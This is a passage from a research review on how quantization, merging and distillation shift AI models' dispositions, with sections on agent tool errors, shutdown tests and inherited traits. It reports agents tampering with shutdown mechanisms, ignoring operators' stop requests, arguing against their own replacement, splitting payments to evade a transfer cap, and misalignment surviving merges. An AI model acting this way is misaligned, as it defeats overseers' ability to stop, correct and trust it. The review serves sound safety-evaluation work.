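For example, suppose a parent model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and its build gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. Total variation is 0.08, KL divergence is 0.014, and the most probable token has changed. At another position, the probabilities go from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. Total variation is again 0.08 and KL divergence is twice as large, but the most probable token is the same. Neither measure is therefore enough to tell whether the most probable token changed at a single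 position.

Over many positions, total variation is close to the flip rate, the share of positions where the most probable next token differs between two models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals on the same text. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means about 5 percent of the top tokens have changed.

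KL divergence is harder to interpret because flips grow roughly with its square root, so halving it removes only about 30 percent of them. The conversion from KL divergence to flips also varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the smaller KL divergence in 10.8 percent of cases and the smaller total variation in 1.3 percent. KL divergence almost always ranked copies of one model correctly on a single text. Testers should therefore be wary of comparing KL figures from different model pages.

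The near-equality was weaker for one of three further models tested, whose ratio fell to 0.91 on computer code. Felicio did not study distillation or merging, and warns that fine-tuned models need their own check. A changed token may also be a harmless synonym that leaves the answer the same, or it may send the rest of the reply in a different direction.

### Distance without direction

KL divergence and flip rate measure how much a compressed or merged model differs from the original, but not whether it got better or worse. A model that became more honest could therefore score the same as one that became less honest. In one comparison by Felicio, two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence from the original and nearly the same flip rate on school arithmetic problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

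Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two components. Let *V* be the number of flips among *N* items, and *f* the share of flips that are improvements. Then

build's score = parent's score + (*V*/*N*) · (2*f* − 1)

If 140 of 1,000 items flip, the score stays the same when *f* is 0.5 and falls by 2.8 points when *f* is 0.4. The researchers measured flips and *f* in 28 quantized builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following.

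Across all the builds, higher KL divergence went with a lower score (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the builds closest to their parent, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. In those builds, KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but not significantly with the share of flips that were improvements.

The correlation vanishes partly because Nikolić and colleagues placed the cutoff for "close" where the correlation was no longer significant. They got similar results when they used every build that kept 99 percent of its parent's score. But the scores of such similar builds differ partly by sampling error, which would weaken any correlation. Their test on individual prompts is more persuasive. For coding problems that only one of two builds had solved, they picked the build with the lower KL divergence on that problem. It was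 the successful one 42 to 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

A large distance from the parent model is therefore a good sign of serious damage, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that a disposition has survived. Many of these measurements also use Wikipedia articles, which don't cover how a model replies to prompts about honesty or shutdown. Measuring the distance on such replies would fix that, but someone would still have to read the replies that changed to see in which direction they changed.

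### How noise can make a rare behaviour more common

Noise can raise the rate of a rare behaviour even when it has no preferred direction, because there are many more items on which the behaviour could appear than on which it could disappear. In a hypothetical example, a parent model makes 980 acceptable decisions and 20 unacceptable ones. Rounding flips 1 percent of the acceptable decisions, and 10 percent of the unacceptable ones because their margins are narrower. About ten decisions become unacceptable and two become acceptable, so the unacceptable count rises from 20 to about 28.

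That is an increase of about 40 percent, but the share of acceptable decisions falls only from 98.0 to 97.2 percent. To keep the count at 20, the unacceptable decisions would have to flip 49 times as often as the acceptable ones. In the knowledge tests of Dutta and colleagues, wrong answers flipped only about one and a half to five times as often as right ones, but wrong answers were common enough for the flips in each direction to balance. The same arithmetic may contribute to the amplified errors that *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* describes in quantized agents.

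Pairing helps to detect such a rise. If the two sets of decisions are treated as separate samples, a rise from 20 to 28 unacceptable decisions in 1,000 could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.24). In the paired data, ten decisions changed for the worse and two for the better, which would be fairly unlikely if both directions were equally probable (*p* ≈ 0.04).

Real models show an extreme version of the effect. When Rath and Maliakkal pruned half of Gemma-2-9B's weights at random, the model could no longer use language properly and its answers became guesses among three options. Its rate of stereotypical answers rose from 6.5 percent to about a third, as expected from guessing. The rate rose because the parent's was far below that level, not because the pruning favored stereotypes. Wanda-pruned Mistral gave stereotypical answers 51.9 percent of the time, well above the rate for guessing, so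 noise alone cannot explain the change.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the size of the change a tester wants to detect, and rare behaviours need many. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time and detect a real change 80 percent of the time. For two separate samples with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items per model is

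*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise in a behaviour's rate from 2 to 4 percent takes about 1,140 prompts for each model. A test with 200 prompts would usually miss this doubling.

For paired answers, the number of flips takes the place of the rates. The formula for the test's power in Kübler and colleagues, adapted to look for changes in either direction, gives

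*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *d* / δ²

where *d* is the share of items that flip and δ is the net change. If 14 percent of items flip, detecting a net change of two points takes about 2,700 pairs. The requirement falls when flips are rare. If the rise from 2 to 4 percent consists of 3 percent of items getting worse and 1 percent getting better, about 780 pairs are enough, compared with 1,140 items per model without pairing.

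If a model never misbehaves in 300 trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be near 1 percent. A model with a 1 percent rate has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of behaving well in all 300. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 rewordings of one scenario provide less evidence than 300 different scenarios.

### Testing for equivalence

Developers who compress a model usually want to show that nothing important has changed. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small test can miss a real one. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that any change is small. The tester first sets a margin, such as two points either way, and then tries to rule out a difference larger than that. In the standard version, called *two one-sided tests* or TOST, the compressed model passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the net change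 lies entirely within the margin.

In the example with 70 flips each way, the 90 percent interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. The build would just pass at a margin of two points but fail at a margin of one, because a test with 1,000 items cannot rule out a decline of 1.5 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many test items are needed to show that two models' average scores differ by no more than a given margin. For a margin of two points and 80 percent power, with 14 percent of items flipping (a typical figure for MMLU), Singh's tables give 2,164 items. That is too low for this two-sided claim, which needs about 3,000. Both one-sided tests must succeed, and if each does so 80 percent of the time when the true difference is zero, both succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Singh's figure is enough to show that the build is no more than two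 points *worse*, which is often the claim that matters for safety. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, and any real difference between the models raises it further.

The result of an equivalence test depends largely on the margin chosen. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example from outside compression. For four models, McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but all four passed an equivalence test because the margin was ten points. Both results are valid because a real difference can be smaller than the tester cares about. However, a margin that suits puzzle scores may be far too wide for a rare behaviour. If a parent model lies to users in 2 percent of cases, its build could lie almost twice as often and still pass with a margin of two points.

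An equivalence test also measures only the net change in score. With enough items, a build that flips on 14 percent of them can pass at almost any margin if the flips largely cancel out. Singh used public records to compare the scores of compressed models and their originals, with 1,707 pairs of scores, each on a single task. The typical flip rate was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Singh therefore wants developers to report flips alongside the net change and to publish the answers to individual items.

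Few safety tests of compressed and merged language models detect changes beyond refusal. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model pages and vendors' documentation. None came with a numerical margin for equivalence set in advance or with item-level answers for the tasks in question. The claims may well be true, but an outsider could not count how many answers flipped without running both models again.

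## Agents, tool use and deference to correction after compression

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a payment system or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step. Most of the comparisons so far scored single replies. A model that follows a rule in conversation often breaks it when acting as an agent, so those results may not carry over.

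### Rules in text and rules in action

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on the same requests with and without tools. The models worked for a simulated bank that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to avoid the cap. Some requests were plain, while others presented the transfer as an internal correction, required arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency. Without tools, a model could break the rules only in the advice it gave.

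Llama never attempted a forbidden transfer in the text-only tests. With tools, it attempted or completed one in 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of requests presented as internal corrections. Mistral's rates with tools were 0 and 76 percent. In one example, a model without tools declined to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it sent two payments of $1,000.

Only Llama complied perfectly in text, although the paper's abstract states that both models did. Mistral broke the policy in text in 18 percent of the emergencies, the same rate as with tools, so the text test detected that weakness.

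Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of the runs with arithmetic but completed them in only 41 percent. They conclude that a guardrail can hide a model's attempts. However, half of the tool runs used a version of the bank that blocked such transfers, and 41 is exactly half of 82, so the gap may only reflect the inclusion of blocked runs.

The study indicates that good conduct in text is weak evidence of good conduct with tools, though it did not compare a parent model with a compressed build. A tester who finds the two equally compliant in conversation still has to run both as agents.

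### A steady score with twice the errors

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues tested parent models and their compressed builds as agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a customer's request over a long conversation. In its telecom tasks, the agent controls some tools and the customer controls others, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone. Each model attempted 114 tasks four times at 16, 8 and 4 bits, for 456 episodes at each precision. The same full-precision model played the customer in every episode.

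The telecom results, in percent, were:

| Model | Task score, 16 bits | Task score, 4 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 16 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.51 | 38.26 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.26 | 23.05 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
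| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Gemma-4-31B's score fell by 1.3 points at 4 bits, which is less than the difference between two runs of the same model. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The 4-bit agent also made more calls per episode, so the number of these errors rose from 649 to 1,646.

Only 3 of the 1,646 errors named a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried to call, and 23 of the 24 tool names that came up were real tools on the customer's side. The 16-bit model already confused its own role with the customer's, and quantization made it do so more often. The increase was about 18 points in the third of tasks where the 16-bit model made this error least often and about 17 points in the third where it made it most often.

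The score barely changed because τ²-bench allows ten failed tool calls before it ends an episode. Failed calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode, but both versions completed 55 percent of the episodes in which a call had failed. The number of episodes that reached the limit rose from 5 to 46. All 46 scored zero, so many must have been on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

Jang and colleagues then used the logs to estimate the score under stricter limits, counting a success only if the agent had made no more than a given number of failed calls. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 points with a limit of ten failed calls to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. They did not rerun the agents under these limits. The projection partly reflects the 4-bit agent's higher number of failed calls, but it gives an idea of how much those failures would lower the score where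 a system allows few retries.

The other models tested on the telecom tasks showed little or no damage. Neither Qwen-3.6 model changed significantly, and both had made almost no such errors at 16 bits. None of the six models made significantly more of these errors at 8 bits. In the retail tasks, where the typical error is a wrong customer or order number, none of the four models tested made significantly more of these errors at 4 bits.

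A high error rate in the parent model is therefore a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict a large increase after compression. At 16 bits, Gemma-4-26B-A4B called unavailable tools about as often as Gemma-4-31B, yet its rate hardly rose at 4 bits. A low rate does not rule out an increase either, since Qwen-3.5-27B's rate started very low and more than quadrupled. The Gemma and Qwen builds also used different 4-bit settings, which may explain part of the difference between the families.

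When the researchers reminded the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B agent of its tool list after each failed call, it called unavailable tools only 2.9 percent of the time, and its score rose to 71.3. The model could still distinguish its own tools from the customer's, but it did so less often without a reminder. The error therefore seems more like a changed propensity than a lost ability.

### Different routes to the same score

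Quantization can also change how an agent works, not just make its existing mistakes more frequent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models 115 programming-contest problems and a tool for running code. They tested each model three times at 16 bits and with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. No quantized version lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, although a drop of about three points in the largest model was close to significant.

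The 16-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of its 345 attempts, 17 of them without running any code. The AWQ build succeeded in 25, and ran code first each time. Devstral-Small, a model made for agent work, changed in the opposite direction, trying to use the tool on 42 percent of problems at 16 bits but only 27 percent with AWQ and 21 percent with GPTQ.

Devstral's mix of failures also changed with AWQ. Per run of 115 problems, crashes fell from 53 to 37, while wrong answers rose from 45 to 51 and timeouts from 7 to 10. The accuracy score would not show this change, but a developer who relied on the agent to test its code before submitting it would notice.

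### When the prompt or the scoring reverses the result

How an agent responds to an error matters as much as how often it errs. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) made one tool call fail temporarily and checked whether the agent retried it and finished the task. The study compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 order-management tasks under five prompts, but did not include the original 16-bit models.

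Qwen's result depended on the prompt. On the ten tasks that both builds could complete without a fault, the 4-bit build's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher than the 8-bit build's under a prompt written as numbered rules, but 35 points lower under a prompt of terse commands. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. However, the five prompts differed in substance as well as wording, and only one explicitly told the agent to try repeatedly before giving up on a tool.

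Llama's result depended on the scoring. The table gives the 8-bit build's advantage over the 4-bit build, in points, under the terse prompt:

| Tasks included | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Those each build completed without a fault | −17.5 | −42.9 |
| Those both builds completed without a fault | 0.0 | −33.3 |
| All 20, with the rest counted as failures | +28.3 | −15.0 |

Under lenient scoring, the 8-bit build completed 19 tasks without a fault and the 4-bit build only 10. The first row therefore compares the builds on different tasks, which makes the 4-bit build look better than it is. Strict scoring rejects an answer such as "200.0 * 0.5" where the prompt asked for a number. The 8-bit build gave an unevaluated expression like this in 30 of its 38 successful recoveries, and the 4-bit build in 3 of 20. So which build is more reliable depends on whether the software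 that receives the answer can evaluate such expressions. A host can check this for its own system, but these results don't support a general claim that 4-bit agents recover worse.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models on 67 tool-use tasks, most of them with Polish prompts. Performance collapsed in all three between 3-bit and 2-bit quantization, with Bielik-11B's pass rate, for example, falling from 72 to 4 percent, but the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B mostly invented an answer at the first step, while a 7-billion-parameter model derived from it by pruning and distillation ran on for thousands of tokens.

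That derived model also allows a rare comparison of a model before and after pruning and distillation. In six tasks, the agent had instructions to use the first city that a tool returned, even if another city seemed more natural. At 8 bits, Bielik-11B passed all six and the derived model passed none. When Prejzner disregarded formatting errors, the derived model passed 7 of 10 tasks with the same number of tool calls but no such trap. It therefore seems to struggle with following the instruction rather than with the length of the task, although the six tasks share only three underlying routes.

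Prejzner also found a scoring fault that would mislead anyone testing obedience. Some tasks failed the agent for using a tool, even though nothing in the prompt forbade this. Bielik-11B used tools every time at the three precisions Prejzner checked, which was scored as a violation.

The measured damage also depends on the type of agent test. ACBench (Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 agentic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises its results as showing that 4-bit quantization lowered performance on tool use and workflow planning by 1 to 3 percent, but accuracy in real-world applications by 10 to 15 percent. A quantized model can evidently make individual tool calls almost as well as the original and still do noticeably worse at a complete job.

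### From errors to cheating and ignored instructions

Safety testers care less about mistakes, such as calling the wrong tool, than about propensities, such as cheating on a task or disregarding an instruction. It would be useful to know whether quantization makes that kind of behavior more frequent too.

It is reasonable to think that rounding can change whether an agent cheats or complies, as well as which tool it picks. Both depend on choosing one token over another, so a narrow margin between tokens should be equally vulnerable to rounding. Rounding noise also tends to make rare behaviours more common. Gemma's errors were close to ignoring an instruction, since the agent had a list of its tools and tried to use others.

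Long tasks magnify small changes in how often an agent takes a forbidden action. If the chance is 2 percent at each of 20 independent decisions, the agent will take at least one forbidden action in 33 percent of episodes. Doubling the chance to 4 percent raises that to 56 percent.

But by the same arithmetic, compression could make an agent less dangerous when misconduct takes several steps, because the agent becomes less competent at each one. Suppose a scheme takes five steps, which include falsifying a result, altering a log and giving a consistent account of both. A parent model that carries out each step with a probability of 95 percent completes the scheme 77 percent of the time. A compressed build that manages each step 85 percent of the time completes it only 44 percent of the time.

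Noise can also make a common behaviour less frequent, and the errors in a particular build may not act like noise. Kaya's two small models shifted in opposite directions on refusal tests, and Devstral crashed less often after quantization. Jang and colleagues suggest that pruning and distillation should amplify existing failures as quantization does, but distillation trains a student model to imitate its teacher, which may add or remove behaviours.

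The case that compression amplifies lapses is strongest for single-step lapses that the parent model already shows occasionally, such as skipping a confirmation or using a tool without permission, so these are worth retesting first. For planned deception, there is no good basis for predicting even the direction of the change. A clean record in the parent is also limited reassurance when the behaviour is severe. A rise from 0.26 to 1.21 percent hardly matters for calls to nonexistent tools, but it would matter a great deal for the deletion of customer records.

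### How researchers test shutdown

Deference to correction is harder to test than tool use because the tester has to set up a situation that calls for it. In the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the agent had access to the shutdown mechanism, and some models tampered with it to finish their mathematics problems. These models may only have been resolving a conflict between two instructions.

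Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, reduce this ambiguity by directly asking the model to stop. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert the request and observe what the model under test does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that proves the request came from its operator. Six versions of the request cover situations such as a production emergency, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted token budget.

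The 63,000 tests covered seven models and used recordings from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on the developers' sessions. The highest rate for any single model was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, but its rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9 percent.

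In a separate set of runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that an agent would read during its work. An agent should ignore those, since they do not come from its operator. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available (%) | Did not comply, no check (%) | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
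|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, much of the apparent resistance may be caution about an unknown sender. Qwen ignored nearly half of the ordinary requests to stop, but it also ignored every planted one. Gemini usually stopped for both. If a compressed model stopped more often than its parent, it might have become more deferential or easier to fool, and a tester would need both kinds of request to tell which.

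Suspicion does not explain all of the non-compliance. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. In 12 to 26 percent of non-compliant responses, depending on which of the three settings was used, the model gave the priority of the task as its reason. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

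Only 17 percent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29 percent on Terminal-Bench formally postponed or rejected the request to stop. Most of the others issued the next command, so a test that looked for words of refusal would miss them. ShutdownMod itself misses any agent that prevents the request from being sent, for example by persuading its operator that nothing is wrong.

### Shutdown tests on parents and builds

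As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run an agentic shutdown test on both a parent model and its compressed or merged build. The nearest evidence is a conversation test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers show a model the benchmark scores of a deployed system and a slightly better replacement. They ask it twice for a recommendation, first telling it that it is the deployed system, then that it is the replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when told it is that system, but recommends the upgrade when told it is the replacement.

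Rounding to 8 bits changed this rate by no more than three percentage points in any of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 66.2 percent at 16 bits, 64.0 percent at 8 bits and 42.2 percent at 4 bits. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the 4-bit build is much less likely to protect its position than the 16-bit model.

The fall has other possible explanations. A build that recommended the old system in both roles would also get a lower rate, although it would still be arguing against its own replacement. Guessing could also lower the rate, since a model that picked at random would score 25 percent. To explain the whole fall, the build would have to guess in about 58 percent of scenarios, and it would then make the opposite reversal, arguing against its own role both times, in roughly 15 percent of all scenarios. That reversal occurs in about 1 percent of scenarios or fewer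 in most of the full-precision models for which Migliarini and colleagues give a breakdown. They report only the overall rate for the quantized builds, so it is unclear which explanation is right. They think the 4-bit build has lost the precision it needs to keep inventing reasons against an upgrade, which would be a loss of ability rather than a gain in deference.

A low rate is not always desirable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.5 percent, but in a test with real benchmark scores it also agreed to be replaced by models that scored worse.

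Setting rules for incoherent replies before the test can limit the confusion with lost coherence. The plan for *Does post-training quantization change welfare-relevant indicators in open-weight language models?* excludes empty and repetitive replies, and reports a build separately if more than 10 percent of its replies are invalid or its perplexity exceeds 1.5 times its parent's. The study also gives the model a tool for ending the conversation and counts how often the model uses it. This measures a propensity by an action instead of by a judge's reading of the text.

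Correction also takes milder forms than shutdown. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measures how often an agent complies in its next response after someone challenges its conduct, and a tester could use the same challenges on a build. Such a test has to distinguish valid corrections from misleading ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), pruning made models less likely to abandon a right answer after a misleading hint, but also less likely to abandon a wrong answer after a valid correction. That pruning was an experimental intervention, not a way to save memory, but a pruned build that looks less sycophantic may still just be harder to correct.

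ShutdownMod would suit a comparison of parent and build because it can test a model on sessions recorded from another model. Both could receive the same request at the same point in the same session, so earlier differences in their work would not affect the result. The test would still need to be large if non-compliance is rare. With separate samples, detecting a rise in non-compliance from 0.9 to 1.8 percent takes about 2,600 independent trials per model. Biyani and colleagues ran 3,000 per model on each set of recordings, but these came from only 50 tasks or sessions and were not independent. A comparison of that size could therefore miss a doubling in a model as compliant as Qwen was on SWE-bench, though it would probably detect a doubling from the 11.7 percent that Qwen reached on Terminal-Bench.

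## Whether tests catch traits inherited through merging and distillation

A tester who compares a quantized model with the original doesn't know beforehand which disposition, if any, has changed. If a test finds no change, there may be none, or the test may have missed it. Merging and distillation allow a stricter check of the tests, because researchers can give one of the original models a known trait and then see which tests detect it in the merged or distilled model.

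### Merging as arithmetic on differences

For two fine-tuned models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and a common base θ₀, task arithmetic gives the merged model

θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

where α₁ and α₂ set how much of each difference to add. Setting both to one half gives the plain average. Suppose someone averages a coding model and a medical model, and the medical model's training also taught it to flatter users. Three of the weights might be:

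| Base | Coding model | Medical model | Coding difference | Medical difference | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.46 | +0.20 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The merged model gets half of the medical model's change to the second weight, even if that change supports flattery as well as medical knowledge. The arithmetic does not separate skills from traits, since both exist only as changes to the weights. But half of the change does not necessarily produce half of the behaviour.

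The two differences have opposite signs on the first weight, so TIES would keep the larger one, +0.20, and discard the other. When signs conflict, TIES therefore tends to keep the changes from the model whose weights moved further in training.

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments with known traits suggest that this happens only under some conditions.

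### Personality by degrees

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ten "personality vectors", one for each trait and level. They added each vector to the original model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0, and interviewed the 200 merged models with a standard 44-item questionnaire. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

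The correlation between each trait's score and the strength of its vector was above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 4.2 for the original model. At strengths above 1, the traits became more extreme than in the fine-tuned models.

Questionnaire scores are a doubtful guide to a model's behaviour, but the wording of the model's 300-word self-descriptions changed along with them. When made strongly disagreeable, the model wrote about other people with open contempt. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, stayed stable throughout, so a developer who checked only usefulness would have missed the change. Sun and colleagues report no refusal test, so it is unknown whether refusal changed too.

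Merging several vectors made the outcome harder to predict. With five vectors, the average correlation between strength and score fell to about 0.58. Subtracting a vector also did not cleanly reverse a trait. When low-trait vectors were subtracted, all five scores in Sun and colleagues' table fell below the original model's, although they write that subtraction raised the corresponding score. They suggest that subtraction also removes some general conversational ability, because the ten vectors overlap.

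### A known harm, with and without a matching partner

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can also make a model give malicious or reckless answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged models that had this problem. They used LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes that can be added to a base model without altering the base itself. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and both caused broad misalignment.

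The test for broad misalignment used general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A judge model counted the coherent answers it rated as misaligned. The table shows how much of this behaviour survived as the partner's share of the merge increased. The 100 percent baseline is the rate expected from blending the two parents' rates when the partner is misaligned, and the original adapter's rate when the partner is benign.

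| Base model | Partner | 10% partner | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Merging a broadly misaligned model with an equal share of a benign one removed almost all of the misalignment. When both models were broadly misaligned, nearly all of it survived the merge, even though they had learned it from different data.

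Merging reduced the narrow harm less than the broad misalignment. When the benign partner made up 40 percent of the Qwen merge, the merged model kept 37 percent of its bad medical behaviour but only 10 percent of its broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing levels, the share of narrow harm that remained was significantly larger than the share of broad misalignment in 22 of 28 cases and significantly smaller in none. A tester who asked only general questions might therefore clear a model that still gave dangerous medical advice.

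Zhou and Rodolà did not measure refusal. Their medical and financial questions were mostly ordinary requests, such as how to improve one's finances quickly, and the harm was in the advice, so a set of openly harmful requests would not elicit that advice.

How much harmful behavior a merged model inherits also depends on the merging method and the partner. With a 10 percent share of a benign partner, the Qwen merge kept 85 percent of its broad misalignment under simple averaging but 48 percent under TIES. An adapter trained for a retrieval task removed both the broad and the narrow harm at a 10 percent share when the researchers merged it without rescaling. Auditing one component can therefore overstate the danger of a merge as well as understate it.

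It would be more worrying if merging produced traits that neither parent had. The closest evidence concerns an ability, and comes from Zhou and Rodolà, who also studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. On 23.7 percent of prompts, an adapter trained on two tasks together recovered a secret word that the other model was hiding. The two adapters trained on one task each did so on at most 9.5 percent, and merges of those two did so on 6.2 to 12.6 percent. The best merge was therefore slightly better than either parent but much worse than the jointly trained adapter. The study covers only adapters, so merges of whole models could behave differently.

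### A merge that kept its refusals

Choudhary and colleagues merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale and the other trained to refuse jailbreaks. Each contributed equally to the merge. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
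| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merge by averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merge by DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All three merges look almost as safe as the refusal model when judged only by refusal rate, but they lost most or all of the other parent's skill. The two parents' weight changes had almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.011), so they conflicted little. But the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large in every layer, so they dominated the merge.

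The size of the changes does not fully explain the low grading accuracy. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on far fewer examples, which shrank its changes, averaging and TIES still left grading accuracy at 10.5 percent or below. DARE-TIES raised it to 20.0 percent, but the resulting model refused only 29.2 percent of jailbreaks.

They conclude that refusal had overwritten the recognition of harm, but the grading scores do not quite establish this. The merged models scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from random guessing among four grades, so they must often have given no valid grade. The original Gemma scored 0.3 percent, probably because it had not learned the required format rather than because it could not recognise harm. Merging may have reduced the models' tendency to give grades more than their knowledge of what is harmful.

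A test of dangerous knowledge can also miss a change in behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-trained models back towards their base models, which lack that training. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell to the base models' level of about 43 to 60 percent. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed roughly flat, at 60 to 62 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as a base model that anyone can already download, but this does little to reassure a user who expected it to be as safe as its instruction-trained parent.

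### Traits passed on through unrelated text

In distillation, a student can pick up a trait even when the training text does not display it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
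4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, whose training numbers came from a teacher without the trait.

The first student names the teacher's favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

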